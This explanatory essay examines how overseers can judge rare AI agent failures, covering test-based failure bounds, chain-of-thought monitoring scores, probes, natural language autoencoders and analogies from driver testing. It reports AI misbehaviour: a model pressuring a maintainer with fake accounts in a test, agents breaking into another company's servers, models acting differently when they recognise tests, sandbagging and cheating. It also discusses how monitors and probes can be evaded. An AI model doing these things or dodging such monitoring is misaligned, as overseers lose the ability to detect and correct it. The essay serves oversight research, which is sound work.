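Injury crashes are common enough to be counted, but overseers of AI agents often worry more about rare and very damaging failures, such as the deletion of a live database. Tests provide little information about failures that rare.

Suppose an agent fails each job independently with probability *p*. The chance that it completes *n* test jobs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, the upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

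By this calculation, an agent that passed 1,000 tests without a failure could still fail on 0.3% of jobs. A company that gives it 10,000 jobs a day might then have 30 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the agent failed once.

Driving examiners have the same problem and deal with it by judging more than results. A learner pulls away from the kerb only a few times during a test, and usually no cyclist is in the blind spot, so an examiner who only counted collisions would pass almost everybody. A missed blind-spot check is a serious fault even on an empty road, which gives the examiner some evidence every time the learner pulls away.

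Overseers who read an agent's reasoning hope for the same advantage. Suppose that in 40 of the 1,000 clean runs, the agent deleted rows and its reasoning showed no sign that it had considered whether the database was live. The overseer would have found a danger that the results didn't show, but only if the agent would have written about the check had it made one, and on an easy job it might not have.

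The 3/*n* rule also makes two generous assumptions about the tests. It assumes that they are independent, but a thousand tests that differ only in the customers' names may be little more informative than one, because the rest will probably miss any weakness that the first one misses. It also assumes that the tests resemble the work. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of both sides of the medical debate, includes the reply to London that people often expect a drug's effect in a trial to carry over to ordinary care, whereas a model's performance can fall badly when the data change, even at another hospital in the same city. Validation at many sites, which Ghassemi and colleagues would want anyway, partly meets this objection.

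AI agents make the problem worse. Fraudsters who plant instructions on web pages search for the cases in which an agent fails, so the average failure rate over ordinary cases is a poor guide to what they will achieve. Whenever the developer replaces the model, the company also has to start counting failures again.

### When a system recognises the test

Results are also a poor guide if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the agent recognises 900 of the 1,000 tests and takes special care in those. Only the other 100 show how it acts when it thinks the job is real, so the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises all of them, a clean record puts no limit on how often it fails at work. This can happen without any scheming, because the agent may have learned in training that caution is rewarded on tasks that look like tests, much as learner drivers check their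 mirrors more carefully with an examiner in the car.

In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario with other models and described the results that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. Someone who saw only the attack rate would record an improvement without seeing this reason to doubt how much of it would carry over to real work.

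Those statements were useful, but the models might not have written them. If a model had recognised the test without mentioning it, its restraint would have looked like an ordinary success. Reading a model's text can therefore reveal that a test is misleading, but finding no sign of a problem doesn't show that the test is sound.

### What reasoning adds to actions

Researchers can measure how much a monitor gains from reading an agent's reasoning. To do so they need cases where they already know the truth that the monitor is supposed to find. Guan and colleagues use three types of evaluation, which establish that truth in different ways:

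- In an intervention evaluation, researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint that favours one answer, and compare the model's behaviour with and without it. The monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that the change made a difference.
- In a process evaluation, they choose a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to say which steps the model took.
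- In an outcome-property evaluation, they choose a task where they can check the output for the property they care about, such as whether a coding agent cheated. The monitor has to predict the answer from the agent's reasoning or actions.

The full suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

The score is the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone). Other researchers have adopted the score. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), for example, uses it to track models through training.

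Suppose a coding agent cheats in 100 of 200 runs, and a monitor's score is the share of cheating runs it flags multiplied by the share of honest runs it doesn't flag. A monitor given only the agent's actions flags 50 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones, so it scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A monitor also given the agent's reasoning flags 80 of the cheating runs and the same 10 honest ones, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging everything or nothing scores zero, and tossing a coin scores 0.25. Plain accuracy would be a much worse measure, because if the agent cheated in only 2% of runs, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

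But a monitor with a good score may still not be useful. If the agent cheats in 10 of 10,000 runs, the better monitor in this example catches eight of those 10 and raises 999 false alarms.

In intervention evaluations, nobody can tell which individual runs the hint affected, so the monitor is scored on the share of answers it flags. If the model answers B in 30% of runs without the hint and 60% with it, the hint must account for at least half of the B answers in the second group. The monitor gets the full true-positive score if it flags at least half of those B answers. This is lenient, because the answers it flags may not be the ones the hint caused.

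Random variation can also make a hint look effective when it had no effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this distorted one of the team's own results. Scores on a test for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, had seemed to fall late in a training run because the monitor was marked down for not finding sandbagging when the model had mostly stopped doing it. The researchers now use some of the runs to decide whether a hint had a real effect and the rest to calculate the score.

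OpenAI's main result was that, in almost every setting, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Giving a monitor more time to think also helped, and helped more when it could read the reasoning.

The researchers also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". This improved monitoring, but less so when the monitor saw only the model's answer and not the reasoning behind it. An agent's reply to an angry customer, like the PocketOS agent's, is less informative evidence because it gives only the answer.

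One exception was a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, where the reasoning revealed very little. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures even on tasks where the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. OpenAI's main results also come from models no newer than GPT-5 Thinking, and some 2026 models are harder to monitor, as a later section describes. OpenAI warns that its evaluations may be unrealistic and that models may increasingly recognise them, so the tests of monitoring share a weakness with the tests they are meant to supplement.

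A defender of results could also point out that researchers in the outcome-property evaluations know which runs were cheats because they checked the outcome. An overseer who can run the same check in practice has little need for a monitor. Monitors are most valuable where no such check exists, but nobody can score them directly there. The checks can also be wrong. If a model honestly solves a task that the designers thought impossible, the evaluation will count the run as a cheat and penalize a monitor that correctly classified it as honest.

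These experiments show that actions alone leave out a good deal of information a monitor could use, at least in the models OpenAI studied. They do not show that reading the reasoning can replace testing. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI uses monitors that read reasoning to look for misbehaviour among the agents it deploys internally.

### Reasons for the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people could tell that something had gone wrong without reading a chain of thought. The outside investigators were trying to understand how and why it had happened. They could not query the main model, so their best evidence of why the agents had acted was what the agents had written and done at the time.

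Chris Potts, a linguist at Stanford, has argued that monitoring the agents' reasoning during the attack would have provided only imprecise signals that duplicated what OpenAI could have got by monitoring its infrastructure. He may well be right about detection, because an unauthorised connection to another company's server can show up in network logs whatever the agent's reasons for making it. But OpenAI could not work out from those logs what to fix. Clearer boundaries might be enough if the agents had mistaken Hugging Face's systems for part of their exercise, but if they had recognised that the systems belonged to another company and carried on, OpenAI would have to change the model.

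## The case for examining internal states instead

Potts has doubts about monitoring agents' reasoning, but he wants overseers to examine what models compute internally rather than judge agents only by their results. He set out this view in an essay shortly after a July 2026 workshop on chain-of-thought monitoring.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Potts considers a model that reads a question and immediately starts writing the answer. The computation that produced the answer took place before the model wrote anything. Even if the answer is right, that computation may have been faulty, and the model may then get a similar question wrong. The model could still write out some reasoning, but others at the workshop objected that this would mislead readers, since the text would have played no part in producing the answer.

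Some participants therefore wanted models to do all their thinking in the chain of thought, and some would have banned recurrent designs, which were at issue in the dispute over GPT-6 Astra two months later. Potts thinks a model can't put all its thinking into words. A model runs its whole network to write each token, and each run involves far more computation than one token can record. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, computes a list of 3,584 numbers at every layer. It then picks one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000, and that token conveys no more information than about 17 yes-or-no answers.

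Potts's other reason is that models can write reasoning that does not reflect the true causes of their answers. Everyone at the workshop knew this, but many were not very worried, because today's models are not good at deceiving people this way. He found their lack of worry surprising, since they expect AI to keep improving quickly.

This is a good argument that monitoring what a model writes leaves a gap, but it does not show that anyone has the tools to fill it. Potts, who works on interpretability, says he feels conflicted about concluding that his own field is the answer. He has little confidence that its existing tools will be enough, and he thinks chain-of-thought monitoring is useful for now. The gap probably matters most for decisions that a model can easily make without writing anything down, such as deleting some rows.

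### Models that need no separate explanation

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed a more radical solution, to stop using models that need explaining. She argued that a separate explanation of a complicated model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a person affected by a decision cannot tell whether their case is among the other 10%. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wanted models simple enough that their own computation serves as the explanation.

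One of Rudin's examples is a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reported that these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts that can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Because the rules are the model itself, nobody would have to check whether they described it faithfully. A defendant could check whether the court had his age and record right, and could object to the use of his sex.

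Readable rules also helped with the pneumonia predictions that London discussed. Rich Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that researchers noticed the asthma problem by reading the rules in a rule-based model trained on the same data as the neural network.

Rudin's claim that simple models often do as well as complicated ones applies mainly to data that comes in meaningful columns, such as age, income or blood pressure, so it fits many decisions about credit, bail and benefits. A simple model would serve the benefit applicant well, because the reason she received would be the actual reason for the decision. But nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that can hold a conversation or repair software. A company can still put a simple rule around an agent, such as a program that blocks deletions unless the latest backup is less than a day old. People can understand that rule without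 further explanation, but it doesn't show why the agent tried to delete something.

### Reading one fact with a probe

The simplest internal measurement for a language model is a probe. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its agent represents a database as live.

1. The developer collects 2,000 transcripts of database jobs, half on live databases and half on test copies, and makes the two halves as similar as possible in other respects.
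2. It runs the model on each transcript and saves the activations from one layer at one point, such as the token just before the delete command. Each transcript becomes a list of a few thousand numbers with a label, "live" or "test".
3. It fits the probe to most of these lists. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a sum *s*, and converts this into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*). Fitting adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities are high for live databases and low for test copies.
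4. It tests the probe on the transcripts it held back.
5. When the agent is at work, the developer applies the same weights to the activations at the same point and reads off the probability.

If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability of "live" would be about 82%. This requires so little computation that a developer could run it on every token.

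Researchers often measure a probe's success by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used a probe to test whether a hint had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In some prompts, the hint (for instance, that a Stanford professor favoured option D) made the model change its answer, while in others the same hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The transcripts look alike, so only a second run without the hint can distinguish them. Across two small models and two sets of questions, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87.

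Those scores need careful interpretation because hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others usually pointed to the right one. Someone who knew the correct answers could have scored 0.82 on one set of questions without learning anything about the model. On questions where this shortcut didn't help, the probe still scored 0.84 for one model, but there were so few of these questions that the 95% interval runs from 0.67 to 0.96.

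A high probe score shows that the activations contain the information or something correlated with it. Denamganaï describes earlier probes that separated honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly but also responded to some scenarios that were merely about deception. The score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. An agent could represent a database as live without that affecting whether it deletes the rows. Researchers can test for this by changing the activations along the direction the probe reads and checking whether the model behaves differently.

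Probes can still detect things that a model's text doesn't reveal. *Reasoning Theater*, a 2026 paper covered in a later section, used them to show that a model had sometimes settled on its answer well before its written reasoning reached it.

### Turning activations into English

The developer has to choose in advance the question a probe will answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that generates a few short passages of English about an activation without needing a question.

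A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, takes in one activation (here, the whole list of numbers at one layer and token) and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and also improves the reconstructor. The training does not require correct descriptions of activations, which nobody has.

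Success here means a high fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If the guess has an error of 10 and the reconstruction an error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

A high FVE doesn't require readable text. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their scores went up. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised the verbaliser for moving far from that style. These steps are why the descriptions are in plain English. A private code that the reconstructor could decode would score no worse.

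The descriptions have nonetheless been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Its NLA descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

NLAs could also help detect when models recognise a test without mentioning it. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test in 16% of runs of one coding evaluation, though Claude never wrote this down. The figure was below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cannot check these readings against what the model really believed, but the readings generally fell when they made the tests more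 realistic, and rose or fell when they adjusted the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. They warn that a reading of 20% does not mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

A related method uses activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model that produced it believes it is being evaluated. Developers train oracles on questions with known answers. Doing well on new questions of that kind does not guarantee good answers about a model's hidden beliefs, where there are no known answers to check against. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewordings moved oracles' scores by about ten percentage points, and the oracles sometimes made up reasons with great confidence.

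### Do the descriptions explain anything?

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation. Their argument is conceptual, with no new experiments. They imagine describing a state as one that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adding that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

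Šekrst and Geld also reinterpret an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's inventors, who deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Reconstruction worsened most when they deleted true claims, less when they deleted false claims related to the text, and least when they deleted unrelated false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as evidence that the reconstructor can partly distinguish true claims from false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that the order would be the same if the reconstructor responded only to how close a claim was to the topic. Every deleted claim was about the text the model had read, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing with that text.

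Šekrst and Geld are right about the score, but the inventors did not rely on it alone. When Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit", the inventors edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal link, and want researchers to use them to test claims about a model's purposes before an audit relies on those claims.

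Their most serious objection is that it may be impossible to check the tool's descriptions in the cases where overseers most want to use it. The inventors advise people to treat descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. That works for a strange rhyme or a reply in the wrong language, but there may be no other way to confirm a concealed aim in a real model.

Experiments support much of the criticism. Denamganaï cites work by Zhang and Turner, who deliberately started one NLA off with implausible descriptions. It finished with an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a standard NLA, but a judge rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) raises a further doubt about FVE by suggesting that matching activations closely may not be enough to reproduce a model's behaviour.

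Denamganaï also tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. Each true account appeared alongside up to eight copies with one or two details changed. A language model that read the conversation itself nearly always chose correctly. For one model, reading the NLA's description closed only about 12% of the gap between the reader's score with a mismatched description and a perfect score, and for another it closed about 25%. The reader was much better at identifying which conversation a description came from. The comparison is a little unfair to NLAs, since each description came from a single activation near the end of the conversation, which may not have contained the details.

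In the hint experiment, the probe found evidence in the activations of whether the hint had mattered, but none of the more than 1,000 NLA descriptions taken at the same point mentioned a hint. The models were small and had one NLA each, so a better NLA might do better.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that arose without planted hints. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function's output in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with NLAs, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders (which break an activation into labelled features) than with the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions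 usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they described the feature as a cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed it.

NLAs did better at finding a motive that researchers had planted. Anthropic reports that automated auditors with NLAs identified it in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour is easier to find because it shows up as content that does not belong in the conversation. A natural mistake usually comes from something already in the conversation, such as the word "max", and it is hard to work out that this was the cause. An NLA may therefore help an overseer notice something odd in the agent's activations, but it is a poor guide to why the agent deleted the rows.

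The newest work gives limited reason for optimism. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave NLAs activations from several layers and earlier positions, and briefly rewarded them for making true claims. Most of their test scores improved, and the descriptions contained fewer false claims. But the reward covered only claims that a judge could verify from the text, and overseers can already check those themselves. Prolonging the reward made the descriptions vague. Some scores, including one for revealing how a model solved mathematics problems without writing out its steps, also peaked early in training and then declined while reconstruction kept improving, as one would expect if reconstruction and explanation are different goals.

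### Narrow tools and expensive ones

A probe for live databases gives no warning if the agent is following a fraudster's instructions. The developer could train a second probe for that, and hundreds more for other dangers, but would still need to think of each danger and collect labelled examples of it.

NLAs are supposed to help with dangers nobody has thought of, and the Russian replies are a good example. Karvonen and colleagues are sceptical even of this. They described four puzzling behaviours from the original NLA paper, including the Russian replies, to two older Claude models and asked for likely causes. At least 60% of the time, the models' first three guesses included the cause the NLA had suggested. But guessing from a description only works once someone has noticed the behaviour, and an NLA might draw attention to a problem before it affects what the model does.

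Searching for such problems takes a lot of computation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing needed fewer descriptions because they averaged activations over longer stretches of text before describing them. Averaging helped reveal when a model was inventing records, because the sign of this was present throughout the invented passage, but it made a secret word harder to find, because the word was most visible at one point. An overseer who doesn't know what to look for won't know how long to make the stretches.

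### Who can check the reading

A bank customer could understand an NLA's description of why a system rejected her loan, but she could not check it without the model's activations and the means to alter them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that even after an incident, the company using a model typically has only partial access, and an outside regulator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A requirement to report internal measurements would therefore often mean relying on the developer's account of its own model, unless it also gave outsiders access.

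Fluent English may make this problem worse because, unlike a table of probe scores, it doesn't look like something that needs an expert to interpret. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts will treat a description as testimony, or treat the absence of a worrying description as proof of innocence. That absence is especially weak evidence, given that more than 1,000 descriptions did not mention a hint.

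### Training on internal measurements

Internal measurements may also stop working if developers train models to produce good readings. If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects an intention to deceive, training can reduce the penalty by removing the intention, or by changing how the model represents it so that the probe no longer detects it. The reading is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A later section covers how training affects signals in practice.

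Keeping the probe out of training avoids the direct version of this problem, but a developer who discards every model the probe flags is still selecting for good readings, as can happen with chains of thought. Internal signals may also weaken for other reasons. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine these signals and four other sources of evidence. It concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention.

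Developers can fit a new probe after each round of training if the information is still in the activations. This is easy for a fact such as whether a database is live, because they can set up as many live and test databases as they like. To fit a new probe for a hidden intention, they would first need examples where they knew the model had one.

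## Whether required signals track attention in people

People's attention is easier to study than a model's hidden intentions because researchers can put a hazard in front of someone, record where they look, and check whether they noticed it.

### What a missed check reveals

British examiners treat a learner who fails to look more severely than one who looks and gets it wrong. Under DVSA guidance, a candidate who looks before pulling out of a junction but misjudges the distance of an approaching car and makes it slow down gets only a driving fault, as long as nobody was at risk. That candidate needs practice at judging distances. A candidate who pulls out without looking properly is relying on luck and fails, just as for a missed blind-spot check.

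Learner drivers know that examiners look for mirror and blind-spot checks, but many still leave them out. In webinar slides, the DVSA (2024) ranked poor use of mirrors second and unsafe moving off third among the ten most common reasons for failing the driving test. One of its examples is a candidate who repeatedly pulls away from the side of the road without checking the blind spot. A missing check is therefore fairly good evidence that something is wrong.

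A check that the learner does make is weaker evidence, especially if an instructor has taught them to exaggerate it. Some learners even look the wrong way. The DVSA's list of faults includes checking only over the left shoulder when moving off after a normal stop, although traffic in Britain comes from the right. Examiners also make allowances when a check would interfere with driving. For instance, the DVSA accepts that a learner leaving a mini roundabout may be too busy controlling the car to check the mirrors.

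### Eyes on the hazard

Road safety researchers use the phrase "looked but failed to see" for crashes in which a driver looked towards another road user but did not notice them. *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), a report for Britain's Department for Transport, explains why a camera in the car may miss this. Drivers who are on a hands-free call, or whose minds are wandering, tend to stare straight ahead and scan less. A camera that measured only whether the eyes were on the road ahead could rate such a driver as more attentive than one who keeps checking the mirrors and side roads.

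People can miss hazards even when they are looking for them. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues, who showed people photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and asked whether each was a safe place to drive. One in ten did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing beside it.

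With so little time, some of them may never have looked at the right spot. Drew, Vo and Wolfe ruled out that explanation in their 2013 study by tracking people's eyes. They asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty of the 24 did not see it, though most of those 20 had looked straight at it. A gorilla has no medical importance, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes similar experiments with findings that do, such as a large breast mass.

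An experiment with drivers is more relevant to people who oversee automation. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 106 Volvo employees follow another vehicle around a test track in cars that steered and kept their distance almost flawlessly. The drivers were told to supervise and could brake or steer at any time. After half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved around either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, usually leaving the drivers about three seconds to react.

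For 76 of the drivers, the car would not brake by itself. These drivers got reminders if they looked away too much. Some had to keep their hands on the wheel, and some had taken a class on the system's limitations about a week earlier. The reminders kept their eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to mismatched expectations, because the drivers could see the obstacle but did not understand that they would have to act. A later analysis of the same 76 drives found that only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed, and that making people hold the wheel did not change how they responded. The experiment cannot show how many crashes the reminders prevented, because the only drivers without reminders had a car that braked for them. But checking gaze alone would not have identified the 21 drivers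 who were about to crash.

### Learning what the car measures

In ordinary use, drivers have weeks to get used to a reminder, and they often have something they would rather be doing. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had previously used a system like Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but leaves the driver responsible. The car could not directly detect a hand on the wheel, so it relied on small turning forces. If it detected none, it displayed a message and a flashing light, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

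Between the first week and the fourth, alerts that went beyond the silent first stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles, while silent alerts rose from 262 to 331. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the wheel before an alert escalated. Around the silent alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. Counting only the escalated alerts would have made drivers seem more attentive over time.

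The system also wrongly alerted drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, because a resting hand does not necessarily turn it. In about half of the silent alerts where the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one was on the wheel beforehand. Drivers ended 3% of all alerts by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

Responding to the alerts also took attention away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a silent alert and 56% of the time during it, mainly because they looked at the display instead. The DVSA warns learners about a similar problem when it tells them not to exaggerate their head movements. One driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to avoid accidentally switching Autopilot off when "trying to show the car" that their hands were on the wheel.

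Mueller and colleagues are more positive about the reminders. They argue that robust safeguards can shape safer driving. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, though a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The study was small and examined behaviour only around alerts, so it cannot show whether attention got worse over whole trips. It does show that drivers adapted to the system's rules, which were about turning force.

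Better sensors would remove some of these errors. Carsten and colleagues recommend touch sensors, which one manufacturer says can detect a hand in less than half a second. Victor's results suggest that such sensors would mostly improve the evidence about hands rather than attention.

Train cabs have a related device that sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes if the driver does nothing for a set time, or does only one thing continuously. Carsten and colleagues point out that it confirms the driver is responsive, which is useful if the driver falls ill or asleep. It does not show whether the driver has seen the signal ahead.

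### Pointing, calling and clicking

Japanese railway staff use a more demanding routine, known as pointing and calling. A driver who comes to a signal points at it and says aloud what it shows. In the 1990s, Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto tested the routine at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute with a laboratory task in which people had to press the right button. People made errors 2.38% of the time when they neither pointed nor called, 1.5% when they only pointed, 1.0% when they only called, and 0.38% when they did both.

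The experiment showed that pointing and calling made people more accurate at pressing buttons, but that task is much simpler than driving a train. The experiment was also too short to show whether the routine still helps after ten thousand signals. It did not test whether an observer could use the routine to tell who was paying attention, which is what an examiner would most want to know. However, an observer who can see the signal does learn something about a driver's attention when the driver points at a red light and calls out "green".

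Some cars keep drivers involved by leaving them part of the steering, which Carsten and colleagues consider promising. Nissan's ProPilot Assist works this way, and in a survey they cite, 38% of its users said they had never received an inattention warning, compared with 16% for Autopilot and 10% for General Motors' hands-off Super Cruise. Differences between the drivers, or between the cars' warning systems, could explain much of that gap, but shared steering could plausibly have a real effect. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that a driver's gaze normally guides the hands, and that automated steering breaks this connection.

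Hazard perception tests provide better evidence that a required signal can show what someone has noticed. In the British version, learners watch video clips and click when they see a hazard developing. Earlier clicks earn more points, up to five per hazard, but learners who click continuously or in a pattern score nothing for that clip. The click is as artificial as an exaggerated head turn, but the testers know when each hazard appears, and a learner who has not spotted it will struggle to click at the right moment.

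Scores on such tests are also somewhat related to crashes. In 2015, Horswill, Hill and Wetton compared results from the test in Queensland, Australia, with crash records. Drivers who had failed were about 25% more likely to crash in the following year. That difference is modest, and a test taken once cannot show whether a driver who passed will be attentive on a later drive.

### Examining drivers who supervise

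Examiners may soon have to assess drivers who supervise a car that drives itself in traffic jams and sometimes hands back control. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) had eight senior Dutch assessors try the driver's role. Each sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road, while a hidden human driver acted as the automation. The assessors thought aloud as they dealt with 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take over. They also took over 43 times without a request, often because the car was holding up other traffic.

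The researchers propose that when candidates receive a request, they should check all around the car, look for the reason behind the request, and confirm afterwards who is in control. Candidates should also take over without being asked when the car's behaviour disrupts traffic. The study shows what experts do, but the assessors did not mark any candidates, so it does not show which of these signs distinguish good supervisors from bad ones.

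Looking for the reason seems the most useful of the proposals, because it comes closest to the understanding that Victor's drivers lacked. A driver can take over quickly without looking for the reason. One assessor's hands went to the buttons automatically when the red alert appeared, although the assessor may not have been ready. A candidate's spoken guess about why the car is handing back control might therefore be more informative than their reaction time, even if the guess is wrong.

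Spoken commentary has its own problems as evidence. Bazilinskyy and colleagues acknowledge that thinking aloud may have made the assessors more analytical than usual, which would distort the measurement but could be useful on the road. A Dutch driving test lasts around 30 minutes, so commentary during one would also reveal little about attention on a long automated journey. The assessors mostly kept watching the traffic even though their instructions allowed them to look away, and one attributed this to professional habit. Ordinary drivers would probably be less careful.

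### Which lessons apply to AI systems

The signals that worked best were hard to produce correctly without taking in what they were about. Nobody can keep calling out a signal's colour correctly without reading it, but a driver can nudge a steering wheel without noticing a stationary car ahead. Gaze falls in between, because drivers who never look at an obstacle are unlikely to see it, but those who do look may not realise they have to brake.

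This suggests that the company should ask the agent that is about to delete customer records for something it can check. The date of the last backup is closer to the colour of a railway signal than a written assurance is, as long as the company looks up the date itself. The company could also run something like a hazard perception test by giving the agent a backup that is three months old and seeing whether it stops. If the agent carried on, it would be making the same mistake as the 21 drivers.

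The comparison with people has limits. Pointing and calling presumably helps because people's minds wander during routine work. A model may not have this problem, so making it announce every check might only produce more text, unless the task is hard enough that the model needs the text as working memory. Drivers also have a strong reason to act on what they see, because a crash could injure them. And the Tesla drivers learned the system's rules from an average of 276 alerts each, while a developer can put a model through far more graded attempts, with effects that a later section describes.

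Eye tracking at least records where someone's eyes were pointing. It is less certain that a heatmap reveals even that much about a model.

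## Whether heatmaps show what a model used

A heatmap can mislead an overseer by marking parts of the input that the model did not use. Even when it marks the right parts, the overseer may not realise what they mean. Researchers have tested for both problems, mostly with medical images.

### How software makes a heatmap

The simplest heatmaps come from derivatives. An image classifier gives each possible label a score, and the derivative of that score with respect to a pixel is how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score for "pneumonia" by 0.02, the derivative is 2. The software calculates this for every pixel, usually ignores the sign, and gives the largest values the strongest colour. With text, it does the same for the numbers that represent each token.

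Grad-CAM, a popular method in medical imaging, makes smoother maps. It uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average derivative of the score with respect to the grid's cells. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the image. If the grids are 7 by 7 and the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square 32 pixels across, so the map looks blurry.

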